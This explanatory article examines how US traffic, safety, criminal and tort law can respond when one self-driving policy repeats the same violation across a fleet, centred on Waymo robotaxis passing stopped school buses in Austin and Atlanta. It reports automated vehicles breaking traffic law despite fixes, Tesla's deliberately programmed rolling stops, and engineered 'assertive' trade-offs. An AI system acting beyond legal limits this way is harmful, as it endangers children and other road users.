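# Legal accountability when one software policy repeats the same violation across a fleet

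## Violations by a person and violations by a fleet

When a company runs thousands of driverless cars on the same software, a traffic violation by one of them is seldom isolated. Any other car in the same situation may do the same thing, and the violations continue until the company changes the software. Traffic law developed to deal with a person who makes a mistake on a particular day. Legislators, regulators, prosecutors and courts in the United States are still working out who should be held responsible, and how, when no person was driving and the same mistake occurs in several cities.

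Much of the experience so far comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving, within set conditions, without needing a human driver. The policy, a term from machine learning, is the software that decides what the system does in each situation, such as whether to brake for a yellow light. An instance is one running copy of the policy, such as the copy driving one car, and a fleet is all the vehicles that run the same policy under one operator. The developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. Waymo is both, but they can be two different companies.

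Much of Waymo's driving policy comes from training. The driving model learns in simulation from rewards and penalties for its actions, and engineers compress large models into smaller ones that can run on a car, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). On the road, a separate layer of software checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Before releasing a safety-relevant update, Waymo measures it against twelve criteria, and a steering committee and a Safety Board help review it, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

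The release then goes to the cars in stages. One urgent fix in November 2025 took twelve days to reach all 3,067 affected vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo (2023) described its updates "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". Identifiable people decide on a specific date to put each version on the road, whereas an ordinary driver's lapse involves no comparable decision.

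### The ordinary law for one driver

Parking is the simplest case because the city can fine the car's owner. In California, a parking violation usually brings a civil penalty, and the registered owner is liable for it together with the driver, under the statute as FindLaw reproduces it. The city doesn't have to find out who parked the car, so the same rules work for driverless cars. Waymo's cars collected 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 up to mid-July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The average in 2024 was $110, so the fine per ticket barely rose even though the number of tickets grew sevenfold from 2024 to 2025.

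A moving violation is an offence committed by driving, such as running a red light, and police traditionally charge the driver. Westbrook (2017), in *The Google Made Me Do It*, gives the example of Michigan, where minor violations are civil infractions with a fine of at most $100 plus costs. A driver who runs a red light there is liable whether or not they noticed it. This is strict liability, which does not depend on intent or carelessness, and it covers most traffic violations, as Hockstad and Fisher (2021) note in *Understanding AV Regulation*.

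Courts have held drivers strictly liable for speeding even when a device failed. In *State v. Baker* (Kansas, 1977), the defendant drove 77 mph in a 55 mph zone and argued that his speeding was not a voluntary act because his cruise control had stuck on "accelerate". The court rejected this defense. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey court had reasoned that a motorist who hands the car to an automatic device is still driving it. In *People v. Caddy*, a Colorado driver was held liable even though the speedometer read ten miles per hour too low and the driver had no reason to suspect it.

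The usual justification for strict liability, which the US Supreme Court gave in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), is that the person responsible can normally prevent the harm with reasonable care. This justification does not always apply. *State v. Miller* describes a case in which the court refused to hold a driver liable because the car's brakes had failed without warning. By this reasoning, a company that writes the software, tests it and can replace it has a weaker excuse than Baker had.

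A single ticket usually carries a small penalty, but human drivers who repeat violations can lose their licences. California's scheme depends on a record kept for each driver. An ordinary safety-related conviction adds one point to that record and a more serious one adds two, as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)*. Under Section 12810.5 of the California Vehicle Code, four points in 12 months, six in 24 or eight in 36 create a presumption that the driver is a negligent operator, and the DMV may then suspend or revoke the licence. Drivers who ask for a hearing can have their mileage taken into account, so someone who drives for a living may get more latitude than someone who drives occasionally. The DMV can also act against a driver with no points after a fatal or serious crash.

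The gravest offences require more than the act. Reckless driving and most forms of vehicular homicide call for mens rea, a culpable state of mind. Westbrook sets out the four levels in the Model Penal Code, a template that has shaped the law of many states:

- Purpose: the person's conscious object is to bring about the result.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
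- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do.

Purpose and knowledge are closely related. Someone who bombs an aircraft carrying 100 people in order to kill two of them acts purposely toward those two and knowingly toward the other 98. Under the Code, a purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a reckless one is ordinarily manslaughter, and a negligent one is negligent homicide. Some states make exceptions. In Michigan, a moving violation in a school zone that causes a death is a felony, and Westbrook reads the statute as requiring no mens rea. Hockstad and Fisher thought in 2021 that legislatures would have to define recklessness for self-driving cars.

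### Four branches of law

Traffic law deals with individual acts on the road, mostly under state codes. Hockstad and Fisher list NHTSA's three purposes for a traffic stop: ending the violation, deterring other drivers, and changing this driver's future behaviour. The last two become difficult when the driver's seat is empty. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to cite. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that a company operator apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. Since 1 July 2026 California police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine of its own.

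Safety regulation covers the product. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards. If a safety defect emerges, they must carry out a recall, which means formally reporting and remedying the defect. For software, the remedy can be an update sent to every vehicle, and the paperwork may follow long afterwards. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled 1,212 units of software older than its 7 November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). States regulate how vehicles operate. A state regulator that licenses a fleet may be able to impose a permit restriction, which limits where, when or how the fleet runs.

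Criminal law can punish companies as well as people. The main basis for holding a company liable is respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for what employees do within their jobs, although how a company acquires a state of mind is disputed.

Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation. A negligence claim depends on whether someone breached a duty of care. A product-liability claim requires an injury, a defective product and a causal link between the two, according to *Mind the Gaps* (2025). Lawyers distinguish a fault in one unit from a design defect, which every unit shares. A bad software policy looks much more like a design defect. In some cases a court can add punitive damages to the compensation to punish the defendant. American courts decide claims over self-driving cars one by one under general principles of tort or contract, according to *Criminal Liability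 in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

### What a fleet changes

Errors in a fleet are correlated because every car has the same policy. Suppose that 4,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of mishandling a certain junction. On average 40 of them will get it wrong, and the number will rarely be far from 40 (the standard deviation is about 6). If 4,000 cars instead share one policy that has a 1% chance of mishandling the junction, the average is still 40, but the actual number is either zero or 4,000, and the standard deviation is about 400. Real fleets are less extreme, since light, traffic and sensor readings differ from car to car, but a city can still face far more errors at once from a fleet than from human drivers with the same average.

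The correlation also affects how much a good record can be relied on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists correlated failures among the problems with road data, and limits its statistical results to the periods between significant software updates. Miles driven on one release are weaker evidence about the next. If thousands of cars do the same thing for the same reason, a court also needs a unit of violation, which is what the law counts as one offence: an act, a vehicle, a victim, a day or a whole course of conduct.

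The company can also see the pattern, because it holds the logs, whereas a police officer sees one car at one junction. Waymo says its automated "Critic" reviews the millions of miles its cars drive each week for undesirable behaviour, including breaches of traffic law. No one has ever had such a view of human drivers. The company may therefore learn of a recurring violation well before any authority does, and outsiders who want to know how often it happens have to rely largely on the company's data.

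To change how 4,000 people drive, a state has to reach all of them, and some will forget or not care. A fleet operator can change every car with one software update, but an update can also introduce a violation. Tesla let some of its cars roll through stop signs with an over-the-air update in October 2020, and arranged to remove the feature with another in early 2022.

### Where a repeated violation comes from

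Tesla deliberately wrote the "rolling stop" rule into Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that needed human supervision; the rule was not an accident of training. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the seven conditions Tesla had set: the function was on in the settings, the car was approaching an all-way stop, its speed was below 5.6 mph, no relevant cars were moving nearby, no pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function, but after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022 it agreed to disable it in 53,822 cars.

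A trade-off that engineers have tuned is harder to classify. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers should neither cross a double yellow line nor obstruct traffic, but a human would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. In a trained system, engineers could get this result without writing an instruction to cross the line, by changing the penalty for blocking the road relative to the penalty for crossing. Waymo has given reporters a similar explanation for its parking tickets, saying that the cars take "the safest action available" while riders get in and out, according to NewsNation. The company chooses the balance and can roughly foresee the results, though it does not choose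 the particular violations.

Other violations come from learned behaviour, or from interactions between parts of the software, that nobody foresaw. This seems to be why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in autumn 2025, since Waymo told NHTSA in a filing that the violations stemmed from a change in how its software predicted the movements of other road users.

Whatever its cause, a violation can continue after the company knows about it. Waymo's engineers identified the school bus behaviour in October 2025, and the last cars received the fix on 17 November. Some delay is hard to avoid, because a hasty patch can introduce a new fault in every car at once. But the longer the delay lasts, the less it looks like time spent on testing.

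The origin of the behaviour doesn't affect a red-light ticket, because strict liability applies whatever the reason for the violation. It could decide the case if the offence requires mens rea (a guilty state of mind).

There are four main views of how the law should respond, and a state could combine them. One is that the company should get a ticket for each violation, as a driver would. Another is that the repetition is a single defect, which a regulator should find and have corrected across the fleet. A third is that prosecutors should charge the company with a crime when its conduct was culpable enough. The fourth is that people the company injures should get compensation from it through civil claims.

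## The test case: Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly broke that law in Austin during the 2025–26 school year, and they also passed stopped buses in Atlanta. None is reported to have hit a child getting on or off a bus. The case is useful for comparing the four views because the company, the school district and two federal agencies have all given written accounts, which don't fully agree.

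### The fault in the August release

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car blocking one is meant to move. This rule is usually helpful, but in autumn 2025 it led cars to drive past school buses they had just stopped for.

The defect began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, according to the recall report Waymo later filed with NHTSA. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm (the hinged stop sign on the side of the bus). The software would then sometimes calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled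 in the arm. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect.

The features for priority vehicles predated the August release, and Waymo says they had not produced this behaviour before. The violations occurred when those features were combined with the new prediction method. With Tesla's rolling stop, by contrast, engineers had written down the illegal manoeuvre and the conditions for it. But people at Waymo had chosen to make the cars clear the way for buses, and the fix adjusted that choice so that the software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying put for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo's lawyers could call the original fault an unforeseen interaction, while opposing lawyers could call it a priority that engineers had set without making an exception for a bus that is loading children.

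### From the first known event to the recall

The first event that Waymo has traced to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring detected the event, and nobody issued a citation. The company realized only later that it was the first of a series.

On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus in an incident that made the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away down the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the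 bus had been blocking the driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children. The Atlanta car stopped first, whereas the car in Waymo's report only slowed to 5 mph, so these may be separate events.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25013) on 17 October, when it had a single media report of an incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

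Waymo's engineers were already investigating in October why the company's cars were passing buses with extended stop arms more often than before. They found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

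Waymo's Safety Board then reviewed the issue on 2 December, including information about how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to conduct a recall. The recall report gives no figures for human drivers and does not explain how much this information affected the decision. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company announced the recall on 5 December and said it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

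Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car began running the new software, so the filing did not change how the cars drove. Waymo had no customers to notify because it owned every affected vehicle.

### Austin's count and its request for a pause

Most of the known violations come from Austin, largely because the school district there had cameras on its buses. The district installed them on all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and they now catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. A city ordinance lets the district mail the citation to the registered owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains. The citations therefore went to Waymo LLC, as parking tickets would.

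The district released videos of 19 violations that Waymo cars committed between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, so its count omits at least seven of the district's violations. Either something else caused them, or Waymo did not connect them with the fault. The two counts also cover different periods, as the district's starts the day before the date of the faulty release and about four weeks before Waymo deployed that release broadly.

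On 5 November, the day it began releasing the hotfix, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD about its software updates. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted five more violations since Waymo's letter and an average of 1.5 a week since the start of term. In one of the five, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

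All five violations happened by 14 November, but some cars did not get the hotfix until the 17th. The cars involved may therefore have been running the old software, so the violations do not prove that the hotfix failed. But the district could not tell which version a passing car was running, and its lawyers understood the letter of 5 November as an assurance from Waymo that the updates were already in place.

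Waymo refused to pause service. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that at a November meeting, company officials at first rejected the district's view that the cars were a threat to students. Shepardson (2025) reported that Waymo did not answer when Reuters asked why it would not stop driving at those hours, and said only that it had "swiftly implemented software updates" and would keep improving. When Waymo announced the recall a day later, it said the fixes were enough and it would not suspend service.

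Local officials had little power to insist. Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, and a new requirement for operators to get state authorisation was not due to take effect until the end of May 2026. The district said it was considering its legal options. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests that Waymo could have taken steps short of a full pause, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or keeping the cars away from buses whose positions were available through online tracking apps. As far as he knew, Waymo did neither.

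On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office also wrote to Waymo, asking whether it had paused driving at those hours or planned to, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. Waymo described the recall as voluntary, and no order compelled it, but a federal investigation was open and the investigators had already raised the subject.

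### Violations after the fix

On 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the hotfix, a Waymo passed another Austin school bus while students were boarding. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a full minute. The district issued Waymo its 20th citation of the school year for this violation. A delay in the rollout could explain the five violations in early November, but not this one.

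Two days later NHTSA sent the company a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), with answers due by 20 January. For each incident, the agency asked for the exact software version, whether remote staff had been involved, and how the system had reached its decision. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which outsiders would need to know to calculate a violation rate. The letter mentioned that failing to answer could bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The Austin tickets for passing school buses were for $300 each.

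In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, and by early March it had issued 25 tickets, according to the Tribune. At $300 each, the tickets total $7,500.

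Pickford argued that Waymo must have known what its cars were doing because it had paid every ticket on time. The payments show that someone at the company was handling the tickets, but not that the information reached the engineers. Waymo wrote in its recall report that the engineers had identified the fault in October, which is better evidence of knowledge. Pickford also said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". Koopman thinks a person with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence, and could see no consequence for Waymo from the state regulator.

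### The remote worker's answer

The earlier violations involved a fault in one software release and a fix that may not have fully worked. A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

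Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars in unclear situations. While the Waymo waited, a fourth car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus without a crash, and the five other than the Waymo were apparently driven by people.

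This car abandoned a correct stop after a human agent gave it wrong information, so the August fault does not explain the violation. In the autumn, cars abandoned correct stops because the software calculated that they were in the way. Changing the priority given to buses would not have corrected the agent's answer.

The violation was not only one worker's mistake, though, because Waymo decided when its cars should request help, how they should word the request, and how they should use the answer. The car had stopped correctly, then proceeded because of a one-word answer from someone more than a thousand miles away. If every car gives such answers the same weight, one agent's mistake could lead any car in the fleet to commit the same violation. NHTSA had already asked in December what criteria the software and the remote staff used to decide whether a car could proceed past a stopped bus,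 and how Waymo designed the interface between them.

Another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its investigation, case HWY26FH007, on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). It covers the 12 January violation and the similar ones in Austin, and Waymo and the school district are parties to it. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, and by early December 2026 the NTSB had not announced a probable cause.

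### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles, almost three-quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*, 2026). A recall query examines whether an earlier recall worked. NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

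The published counts, unlike NHTSA's, show most violations occurring before the software fix. Austin had recorded 19 violations by mid-November 2025 and issued only about six more tickets by March. Atlanta schools recorded six violations in all. Even if all six came after the fix, the later incidents would be only about 12 of 31. NHTSA must be including incidents that the public lists leave out, or counting in a different way. Its December questions covered any alleged incident that Waymo knew of, even if the bus was only starting to extend its stop arm. The agency is keeping confidential both the total number of incidents and the number reported by the manufacturer, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

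The later incidents show that the update did not end the violations, but even if they were the majority, they would not prove that the fix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and much more time has passed since then. The total could have kept growing even if each car became much less likely to pass a stopped bus. To determine whether the fix helped, NHTSA would need to compare the number of violations with the number of buses the cars encountered in each period, and it has not published either figure.

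Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If true, this is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where every bus has cameras. But a violation has to be detected before it can be cited. Koopman notes that reports in Atlanta have depended on observers who happened to see a violation. The first event in Waymo's own chronology led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

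NHTSA could demand a new or wider recall as a result of the query, but opening the query did not mean it had found that the first recall failed. Both federal agencies are also investigating a separate January 2026 incident in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

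## The first view: treat each violation as a driver's offence

The simplest response to the Austin school bus violations is to treat Waymo as the law would treat a person who drove past a stopped bus. The company would get a ticket for each violation, pay the same fine as a human driver, and build up the same kind of record. This approach doesn't require an explanation of how the software went wrong.

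Traffic rules protect the same people whoever is driving. When a Waymo passed a bus in Austin while a student was still in the road, the student was no safer than if a person had been driving. If a company could avoid the penalty by taking the driver out of the car, the student would lose some of the law's protection because of that business decision.

Parity is easy to apply, too. A police officer who sees a car run a red light only has to establish that the light was red, not what went wrong in the software. A ticket can reach the company within days, whereas NHTSA was still investigating the causes of the school bus violations in November 2026. A ticket also doesn't rule out a recall.

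Ticketing robotaxis also lets other road users see that the law treats everyone alike. A driver who would be fined for an illegal U-turn has a grievance if the robotaxi in front makes the same turn without a fine. Trust in autonomous vehicles is already low in San Francisco, where a University of California survey found that 47% of other drivers and 51% of pedestrians and cyclists trusted them, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing. Nobody has shown that tickets would raise those figures.

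The best practical argument for tickets may be the record they leave. Each one records the date, time and place of an offence, and someone outside the company writes it. Without the citations in Austin, outsiders would have had little to compare with the company's count. However, the quality of the record depends on how well violations are detected.

### Why police had nobody to cite

Parity with human drivers failed at first for a procedural reason. In September 2025, police in San Bruno were running an operation against drunk driving when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped the car but issued no citation because there was no driver to cite (ABC7 News, *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn*, 2025).

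The same officers could have ticketed the car for bad parking. *No box for robot* (Mixon, 2026), a column by a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, explains that a moving violation, unlike a parking ticket, is an accusation, so the officer has to accuse somebody.

The rest of California's system relied on that assumption. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told the *Los Angeles Times* that officers had to issue citations to a licensed person, and that the violation then went onto that person's licence (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, Miami Herald, 2026). The U-turn was as illegal as it would have been with a person at the wheel, but the officers had no licensed person to cite.

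The legislature had already dealt with this in 2024, the year before the San Bruno stop, when it passed Assembly Bill 1777, by San Francisco assembly member Phil Ting. But the relevant section could not take effect until the DMV issued regulations. The DMV released a draft in August 2024, made a formal proposal in April 2025, revised it twice after public comment, and adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. Police could use the new procedure from 1 July.

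### California's notice of noncompliance

AB 1777 created the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, a police officer may issue one after observing a vehicle with its autonomous technology engaged allegedly violate the state's Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance. The officer has to observe the violation, so a bystander's video may not be enough. Officer observation is a narrower source of evidence than Austin's bus cameras.

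The officer fills in a form that confirms the technology was engaged and gives the alleged violation, date, time, location and licence plate. The form doesn't have to identify the software release, which an officer at the roadside couldn't know.

If an officer stops the car, the officer leaves the form where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept, or may hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The officer may also tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry. If there is no stop, the officer must send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.

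The manufacturer then has 72 hours from receipt to submit the notice to the DMV electronically. An officer who believed the driving posed a clear or potential danger to others can mark the form for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A company that misses either deadline risks having its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

Under the rules the California DMV adopted in April, the department can then ask the manufacturer for sensor data and video from the incident. It can also send a separate request, a Preliminary Information Notice, for details of every incident of the same type, the software version involved and the steps the company has taken to prevent a recurrence. The company must make a good-faith effort to reply within a reasonable time, or sooner if the DMV believes there may be an imminent hazard. An officer's observation of one car can therefore start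 an inquiry into the whole fleet, which an ordinary traffic ticket cannot do.

After that, Groveman said, the DMV decides what correction is needed, if any. If the company can't correct the problem, or the violations continue, the department may restrict or suspend its operating permit.

The notice is not a fine and does not automatically lead to one. Mixon distinguishes a notice, which informs, from a citation, which accuses. According to the Assembly's briefing paper, the rules specify no penalty for a notice, and it is unclear what the DMV would do on receiving one. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. The manufacturer can still dispute whether the violation happened.

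California's rules put violations on record but omit the financial penalty that full parity would include. Official publicity has obscured this. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV's press release announcing the rules, described them as letting police "cite" companies for moving violations, and news outlets had been promising tickets since the San Bruno stop. A reader could easily conclude that California had adopted full parity.

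That choice has a reasonable defence. Groveman called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", and the DMV can act against a manufacturer in ways that a traffic court cannot. As Police1 summarised the case for the law, the data would help the DMV monitor safety and possibly revoke the permits of companies with excessive violations. On this reasoning, getting the information to the DMV matters more than a fine of a few hundred dollars, which would add little.

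But the DMV has to receive the information, and after a traffic stop it comes through the company. The Assembly's paper notes that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and that officers have no clear way to check whether the manufacturer submitted the notice. The final rules close this gap only where the officer didn't stop the car. The deadline also runs from receipt, but the rules don't specify when a company receives a notice that an officer has left inside an empty car. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026, bystanders filmed a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket still stuck to its windshield.

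It is unclear how many notices police have issued since July, or what came of them. Maxwell's article describes the procedure but gives no count. The California DMV includes the notices in the data that manufacturers must report, so it should be able to produce a total. Maxwell also describes a video of a Waymo speeding past traffic on a San Francisco freeway and apparently trying to pass highway patrol cars that were breaking up the traffic. The officers were well placed to observe a violation, but the patrol had not commented, and it is unknown whether anyone issued a notice. A week later the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It is also unclear whether any notice contributed to that decision.

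### States that name a responsible party

A legislature can avoid the San Bruno problem by deciding in advance who counts as the driver. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when assessing compliance with traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. That same year, Georgia widened its definition of an operator to include a person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move with the system engaged. A 2018 executive order in Arizona provided that whoever tests or operates a fully autonomous vehicle may receive a traffic citation if the vehicle breaks the law. Later legislation, including Texas's Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, may have changed the details of these rules.

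For Waymo the wording makes little difference, because the company owns the cars, develops the system and sends the cars out. It would matter more if one company developed the system and another ran the fleet. Under Texas's wording the owner of the driving system would be responsible, while under Georgia's it would be whoever sets the car in motion, which could mean the fleet operator or conceivably a customer who presses a start button.

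Naming an operator also doesn't make every penalty workable. In 2024, Georgia increased its penalties for passing a stopped school bus through Addy's Law, named after an eight-year-old who was killed crossing the street to her bus. When Waymo's cars began passing buses in Atlanta, Clint Crowe, a state representative who co-sponsored the law, pointed out that most traffic penalties are a fine or a licence suspension, and the cars have no driver's licence to suspend. He thought Georgia would have to rethink who is responsible, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Rick Williams, a state senator and another co-sponsor, called for a complete stoppage of the vehicles and began drafting an oversight bill.

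Austin's camera tickets go to the registered owner, so the city can issue them without establishing who was driving. They are probably the closest the United States has come to testing parity for a serious moving violation.

That trial had mixed results. The district used the record to press Waymo for a pause, but the violations continued. It is hard to tell whether the tickets hastened the software fix, because Waymo was also monitoring the cars. Another drawback of owner liability is that a ticket that doesn't identify the driver ordinarily can't count against anyone's licence, so the 25th violation carried the same $300 penalty as the first.

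### Products culpability

Westbrook proposed a more elaborate answer in 2017 under the name "products culpability". It divides offences into four groups and assigns liability differently in each:

- For simple civil infractions, such as failing to stop at a flashing red signal, the human operator stays liable.
- For strict-liability crimes, the operator also stays liable but can seek reimbursement from the manufacturer under product-liability law.
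- For crimes that require intent, liability depends on whether anyone had the necessary state of mind.
- For negligent homicide, the manufacturer may be liable, depending on the facts.

This scheme is appealing because a court can deal with a $100 ticket without holding a trial about software, and the manufacturer answers directly only when the harm is grave. The right to reimbursement is meant to return the cost to the company that caused the problem.

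The weakness is that the first two groups depend on a human operator. Westbrook had in mind a car whose occupant switches the system on, and conceded that this person would be more a passenger than a driver. A robotaxi has no such person. Its passenger has only hired a ride, and many robotaxis on the road are empty, like the one that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Sending the ticket to a rider would punish someone who could not have prevented the violation and would leave the policy unchanged.

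Even for privately owned cars, the scheme works badly when the same violation repeats. Suppose a software release causes 10,000 owners to get a $100 ticket each. The fines total $1 million, but no owner has much reason to sue the manufacturer over $100. Most would pay, and the manufacturer would bear almost none of the cost. Courts would also see the tickets one at a time, so the pattern could go unnoticed.

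An obvious repair is to substitute the fleet operator for the human operator. The company would then pay the minor tickets itself, as under the Texas and Arizona rules, and reimbursement would matter only if it had bought the system from a separate developer. Unlike an individual owner, a company with thousands of identical tickets would have both the evidence and the incentive to claim the money back. For minor offences, though, this change reduces the original proposal to little more than a rule that the company pays.

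### Licence points for a fleet

Full parity with human drivers would also require licence points. In California, four points in 12 months are enough for the DMV to presume a driver negligent and suspend the licence. But the point system is based on the assumption that each licence represents one person's driving.

If one licence covered a whole fleet, almost any fleet would collect enough points to lose it, however well it drove, because it drives so much. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper, or about 61,000 a day on average. If its cars earned one point for every 100,000 miles, the fleet would reach four points in under a week. A person who drove 12,000 miles a year at that rate would get a point about once every eight years and would never come near a suspension.

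Giving each car its own licence has the opposite effect. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week across the country, or roughly 34,000 miles a year for each of the 3,067 cars in the December recall. At the same rate of one point per 100,000 miles, an average car would collect a third of a point a year. If the violations fell at random, the fleet would commit about 1,000 violations a year and perhaps one car would reach four points. Taking that car off the road would achieve nothing, because its replacement would run the same policy.

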